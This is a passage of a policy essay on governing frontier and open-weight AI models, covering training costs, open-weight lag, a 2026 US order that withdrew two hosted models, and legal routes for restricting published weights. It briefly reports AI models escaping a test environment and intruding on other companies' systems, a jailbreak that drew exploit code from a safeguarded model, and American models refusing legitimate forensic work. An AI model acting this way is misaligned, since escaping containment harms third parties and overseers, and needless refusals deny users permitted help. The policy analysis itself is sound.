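where *N* is the number of active weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active weights, so its initial training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If each chip sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 2,000 chips would need about six weeks. K3 has more than three times as many active weights. The same number of tokens would have brought its training to nearly 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act.

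*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 10<sup>17</sup> operations, based on 2021 hardware. At that price, K2's initial training would have cost about $30 million, and less on newer chips. This leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and later rounds of training, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system is a better guide to what a newcomer would need.

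Few organisations have that much money, and fewer have the staff. Those known to have trained highly capable models include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon in the United States, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax in China. Hardware is also concentrated in these two countries. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The premise that many actors can independently build a frontier model is therefore false at present, but a few dozen is still too many if a single violation would defeat the limit.

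Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that a specialised model of how viral proteins interact with their hosts could take little computing power to train and still help someone develop a biological weapon. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would not cover such a model.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

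As costs fall, more organisations can train a model of a given quality. Heim and Pilz report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They attribute the drop to two trends. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months. Over four years, the first trend cuts the cost of training by a factor of four and the second by a factor of about 40. Together they would reduce $1,000 to about $6, close to the actual figure.

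Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of improving compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given quality, and the performance effect is that each actor can train a better model for the same money. If efficiency improves tenfold, a model that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, so many more companies can build it. But a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. The largest investors can therefore stay ahead even as other companies become able to match their earlier models.

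The access effect matters more to a government worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can plan attacks on power grids. The danger spreads when enough actors can build that model, even if the leaders have built better ones. The performance effect helps if defenders can use the leaders' newer models in time. Heim and Pilz warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

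This account assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms and that each actor's spending stays constant. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, which lengthens their lead. Publishing a model's weights shortens that lead, because everyone else can then use the model without paying to train it.

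### Will small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that money will eventually buy only a slight advantage. They start from a measure called loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly and low when it predicts text well. Their formula for the lowest loss achievable with *C* operations is

*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7.

No amount of computation can remove the 1.7, which reflects how unpredictable human writing is. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the remainder by only about 30%, so each improvement takes more computation than the one before and is smaller.

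They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" one never spends more, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit as chips become 1.4 times more efficient each year and algorithms 2.8 times. With these numbers, the difference in loss between their models is 0.12 after one year and peaks at 0.20 after a little over three. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is then spending about $340 million, because both models are approaching the same limit.

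If this is right, thresholds based on training computation will gradually stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments have a "governance window" while a few large developers are far ahead and rules can focus on them. After that, governments would have to monitor far more systems or control something else, such as data or new algorithms.

The conclusion depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the leader's advantage keeps growing for about ten years. A small difference in loss can also matter a lot in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, their chances of completing 100 steps without a mistake are about 37% and 90%. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, where the leader's advantage lasts longer on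 tasks with more steps.

They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and on text that other models have written. This training can teach abilities that human text doesn't contain, and the authors are unsure whether their theoretical model applies to it. Their data are also mixed. Among models sold at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, the best was catching up with the best model at any price, but when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

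Even if the model is correct, the small developer's lag behind the leader, measured in years, can grow. After ten years, the $1,000 developer has reached the level that the leader reached about five years earlier. The difference in loss is small because the leader has improved little since then. Five years would give defenders a long time to adapt.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are much less than five years behind closed models, because their developers also spend heavily and their users don't have to pay for training. Raschka measured the gap with an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For a given open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

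On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. For earlier releases, Raschka found lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for K3, so the lag has not shrunk steadily. The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached 337 points, not how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. Companies may also have had stronger models in private before releasing them, which would make the true gap larger.

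Epoch AI found that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a combined measure of several cybersecurity tests. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

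AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combined two kinds of test. The older GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. That fits the idea that leaders keep their advantage longest in long tasks, though AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The lag had therefore stayed about the same, while the models anyone could download had become more capable.

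Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may better show how it handles new problems. The shortest published estimates therefore probably understate the lag somewhat.

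A model that is months behind the leading models can still do serious harm. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

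## What happened when a government ordered a hosted model withdrawn?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The department had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix software weaknesses. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a hacker. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access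 to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The letter, which Reuters reporters saw, also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The requirement applied to a company in France, a Canadian student in Boston and any of Anthropic's own engineers who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

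Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How access returned

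Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, but his letter did not mention Fable 5.

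Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and five senators give the same dates in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). News reports and lawyers often say that the models were offline for 18 days, but Fable 5's users waited 19 days, and the first institutions got Mythos 5 back after 14.

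To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind the dispute in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also made three commitments, which Lutnick listed in his letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Separately, it promised officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

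Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The government therefore had more influence over Anthropic's releases after the dispute than before it.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

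David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that result is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with another model.

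But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and its tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A technique that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on a harder one, where Fable 5 would be far more useful to an attacker than a weaker model. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Fable 5 apart from weaker models. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

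The Commerce Department announced no technical findings of its own with the order. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), a bipartisan group of four members asked for the evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

Officials may have had other reasons. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor reported another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

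### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for controlling exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the bureau has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Letters about chips have usually concerned particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented.

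The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other permits a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision could plausibly justify keeping Fable 5 from the Chinese army, but it is a much weaker basis for keeping it from a British hospital.

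Both provisions also require an export or a "deemed export". Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only the model's answers, not its weights.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

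- **The weights.** They fit the definition of technology best, but a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its ordinary customers.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block them.
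- **Access to the running model.** This matches the order most closely but has the weakest legal support, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

The bureau's past statements count against the third theory. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. The bill suggests that Commerce lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

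Commerce could answer that access gives away part of the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers (distillation). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The risk of distillation is also a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar everyone from asking questions.

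Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no court decided the matter. The government clearly had effective authority but its legal authority was in doubt, which is the reverse of what sceptics describe.

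### Why the order worked

Anthropic's staff, not the government, switched off the models. The company complied because it is based in the United States, has enormous assets there and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Openly defying the order would almost certainly have led to punishment, which would have cost the company far more than losing 18 days of sales.

Commerce also had to rely on Anthropic's honesty, because officials would have depended largely on the company's own records to detect whether it was secretly still serving a few foreign customers. Better identity checks might let a future order exempt American users, but every customer would then have to prove their nationality, and a foreigner could still borrow an American's account.

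Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so even with full compliance, anyone who had saved its answers could still use them for distillation.

### The voluntary review programme

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

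The order states that its section on the programme does not authorise mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Lutnick could demand a licence from Anthropic without formally contradicting the president.

Developers began cooperating before the programme was ready. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. In early August, leading companies agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

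Outsiders know the programme's terms mainly from people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework. The large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

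*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused to take part. Anthropic's experience makes that threat believable even if no official makes it explicitly.

#### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Export controls already exempt published weights. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared that officials were about to restrict Chinese open models. A programme that depends on goodwill would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at Monument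 Advocacy, as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3.

The exemption is harder to defend for American developers. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy objects that this alone could let the newer model escape review. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a test before release is arguably more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

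#### Proposals for a legal process

Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts, and the five senators also asked for a public framework in law. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

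The administration still relies on promises from AI companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan based on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Pressure through purchasing

The government had already used its position as a customer to put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "any lawful purpose". In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and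 Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic went to court, and there were two cases because the Pentagon had made parallel designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. HSF Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

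A purchasing ban applies only to the government and its suppliers. Anthropic kept its other customers and released Fable 5 three months later. The appeals court's reasoning also shows why a government might want different things from the same company. The Pentagon was worried by Anthropic's continuing control over its models, but that control also allowed Commerce to have them switched off.

### Did the order push customers towards Chinese models?

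Foreign governments and companies learned in June that the US government could cut off their access to a leading American model without warning. The five senators argue that customers will protect themselves by adopting Chinese or other foreign models. Many of these models are open-weight, so the US government could not withdraw them.

There is good evidence that the order gave customers a reason to switch. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated by their new dependence on American decisions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. After access returned, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses that they might need open models they can own, or might do better to avoid the newest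 models.

The evidence that customers switched is much weaker. The senators mainly cite the share price of one unnamed Chinese AI company, which roughly doubled after the order. A share price reflects what investors expect and can rise for many reasons other than customers switching. The senators also describe Chinese models as cheap and easy to deploy, which would attract customers even if every American model stayed online.

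The senators also cite a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test. The victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work. The senators suggest that pressure from Washington may be making American developers overcautious. If so, the government could drive customers to Chinese models even without ordering another shutdown.

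## Can a government restrict a model once its weights are public?

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and later published its weights. No government could switch K3 off as Commerce had switched off Fable 5, so American officials looked for other ways to limit its use. On 22 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade restrictions were "on the table" over distillation, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Officials were also reportedly considering security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*.

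Four months later, the administration was considering a much milder measure, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. It might require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. This would discourage use without new restrictions that could anger the industry or Beijing. Besides these political risks, a ban would be hard to enforce and to defend in court.

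### Before release

A government can prevent copies only with a rule that applies before the weights are published. Moonshot announced K3 before publishing its weights, so American officials knew they were coming, but only China's government could have ordered the company to withhold them. The United States has this power over developers under its jurisdiction, such as Meta and Amazon.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, he argues that tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks should determine whether open models are more dangerous, instead of lawmakers deciding in advance. Such tests would have to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, because modifying a model can remove its built-in safeguards. No American rule currently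 requires such tests, and the voluntary review programme excludes open-weight models.

Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Rules for American developers don't apply to Chinese ones. Another essay in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere to build on Chinese models. A test that only a few dangerous models failed would drive far fewer of them to Chinese models than a general shutdown would. But such a test would not have stopped K3. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

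### File-sharing platforms and cloud hosts

*Responsibility follows control* points out that open weights divide control among several organisations. One organisation creates the model, a repository distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder connects it to data and users. A government that cannot regulate the creator may still be able to regulate the others.

The best-known repository, Hugging Face, has its headquarters in New York. If the US government ordered it to remove K3, casual users would lose the easiest way to get the model, and programs that automatically download the weights from Hugging Face would stop working. But the order would not affect people who already had a copy, Chinese repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or file-sharing networks that have no central operator. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers,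 and within about a week someone had posted them on such a network.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that people share published weights around the world "in minutes". K3 takes longer because it is 1.56 terabytes. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The delay helps officials only if they act on the day of release.

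A platform would also struggle to recognise modified copies. It can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the hash, as does changing even one weight. The platform would then have to rely on the name and description, which the uploader chooses.

Governments can restrict K3 through cloud companies more effectively than they can restrict small models, because few organisations own the dozen or more accelerators K3 needs. A ban could stop American cloud companies from offering K3 as a ready-made service, which is how many businesses prefer to use a large model. It would be less effective against a customer who rented bare machines and loaded a renamed copy, since cloud companies don't normally inspect the programs their customers run. Foreign cloud companies could also keep offering K3 openly.

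### Businesses that use the model

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American business (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Such use is common, and according to The Jerusalem Post, the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many companies' models, were all Chinese.

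The chairs compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to trace, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

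The comparison with Huawei is right about the difficulty of tracing Chinese models but less convincing about the difficulty of removing them. Replacing Huawei's equipment required engineers to visit each site, whereas a business that reaches a Chinese model through a standard interface can sometimes switch to another model with small changes to its software. Replacing a heavily customised model takes longer, and the chairs estimate that it would take months. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could still take years, mainly because nobody has a list of where they are used.

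The report's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models and other components inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Senator Tom Cotton has asked for a similar ban covering agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He argues that the models' weights may contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger) and that audits cannot reliably rule them out.

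A ban on contractors using Chinese models would probably work fairly well, because the government knows who its contractors are, can make them sign declarations and can cancel the contracts of those who lie. The ban would miss companies that do no government work and contractors who unknowingly buy a product with a renamed Chinese model inside. A bill of materials would help with such products only if every supplier told the next one the truth.

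Companies would also have less reason to evade a ban if they had a good lawful alternative. In the deterrence condition *p* × *f* > *g*, the gain *g* from using K3 illegally is what the company saves compared with the best lawful model. The chairs found that the United States has no open-weight model competitive with the Chinese ones at the price and performance businesses want, and they recommend building one. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). If such a policy succeeded, *g* would fall and a smaller penalty would be enough to deter companies.

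### Private computers

Someone who runs a model offline leaves no record with a provider. To find the model, police would have to search the computer, and in most democracies they need grounds for suspicion first. Lawmakers could make possession a crime, which would let prosecutors add a charge when police seized a computer for another reason. But a user who never attracted attention would face almost no risk of punishment. Few people can run K3 at home for now, but small models soon match larger ones.

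American police cannot reach attackers abroad. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban that every American company obeyed could prevent such an attack only if the attacker depended on an American platform or cloud.

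### Export rules, sanctions and new laws

Most of the legal powers that the US government might use to restrict K3 were designed for sales and shipments. Export regulations generally don't cover software that its developer has freely published, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Gomes notes that a January 2025 rule extended export controls to the weights of certain closed models but not to published weights. Under that rule, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have published them worldwide without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

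The Entity List, which Bessent mentioned, names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with specified goods, software or technology without a licence. If Commerce added Moonshot, the company would find it harder to buy American chips. An American could still download K3, because a download supplies nothing to Moonshot.

Putting a company on the US Entity List has little effect on downloads of its models. Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, is on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee reports that the US standards institute NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Nvidia, an American company, has published a compressed version of an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and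 more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). American users could still have downloaded DeepSeek's published models if the listing had gone ahead.

Sanctions can go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company at all, including paying for its hosted service. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. But the statute exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and no court has decided whether model weights qualify. In 2020 President Trump tried to use the statute against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and courts blocked him, partly because of this exemption.

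The exemption limits the president's emergency powers but does not stop Congress from passing a new law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Congress could similarly bar repositories and cloud companies from distributing a named model. Downloaded copies of K3 would still work, however, because they need no further service from Moonshot, whereas TikTok depends on servers to supply new videos.

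The same difference weakens the comparison with Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company that Commerce barred from the American market in 2024. The Kaspersky order also affected copies already installed, because antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, whereas K3 keeps all of its abilities without them. The International Center for Law & Economics expects orders like the Kaspersky one, which target services and transactions, to have the best chance in court.

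*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For a published model, these are the companies that users still need after its release.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. Until 1996 its export rules classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

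Large companies obeyed the same export controls, and for much of the 1990s American firms sold foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption. The controls therefore changed commercial products but failed to contain a free program. They also did lasting harm, because some websites still accepted the weakened encryption in 2015, when researchers showed how attackers could exploit it.

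In a related dispute, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, publish his academic paper and the source code for an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The court also held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication.

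A three-judge appeals panel agreed in 1999, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get prompt court review. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's ruling. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and the case ended without a final decision. *Bernstein v. United States* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

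Encryption controls restrained companies with customers and assets much better than they restrained individuals with a copy of the software, and this lesson applies well to AI. But PGP could run on an ordinary personal computer, whereas K3 needs a cluster that someone has to sell or rent. This gives governments a control point they lacked with PGP.

The spread of encryption was also mostly good for security, because encryption protects the people who use it. A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and one that could help design a virus might help attackers more. So the history of encryption doesn't show that governments should tolerate the spread of every powerful kind of software.

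### Are weights speech?

Bernstein's case concerned source code, which programmers write and read. Weights are long lists of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them as a statement of ideas. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which American courts regard with particular suspicion.

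Supporters of regulation argue that a law can restrict weights based on what they do. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a ban on transmitting weights that enable dangerous capabilities, and notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but held that the government could restrict its function.

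The opposing view, set out in another essay on Lawfare, is that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. A ban on every Chinese open-weight model would almost certainly fail this test because it would cover harmless models too, though a narrow ban on a model that had given effective help with biological weapons in official tests might pass.

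A Chinese company acting in China, such as Moonshot, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, American users could challenge a ban on K3 even though Moonshot could not.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. Judging by the procedural faults in Bernstein's case, these might include clear criteria, a deadline for officials to decide and quick review by a court. A licensing law with these protections would be more likely to survive if judges decided that weights are speech.

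### Would a ban bind only the law-abiding?

Critics of a ban argue that it would restrict legitimate users but not attackers. Peng says that American companies and researchers would lose access while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks with open models, but says that banning their use by American businesses "does nothing to address this risk", because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

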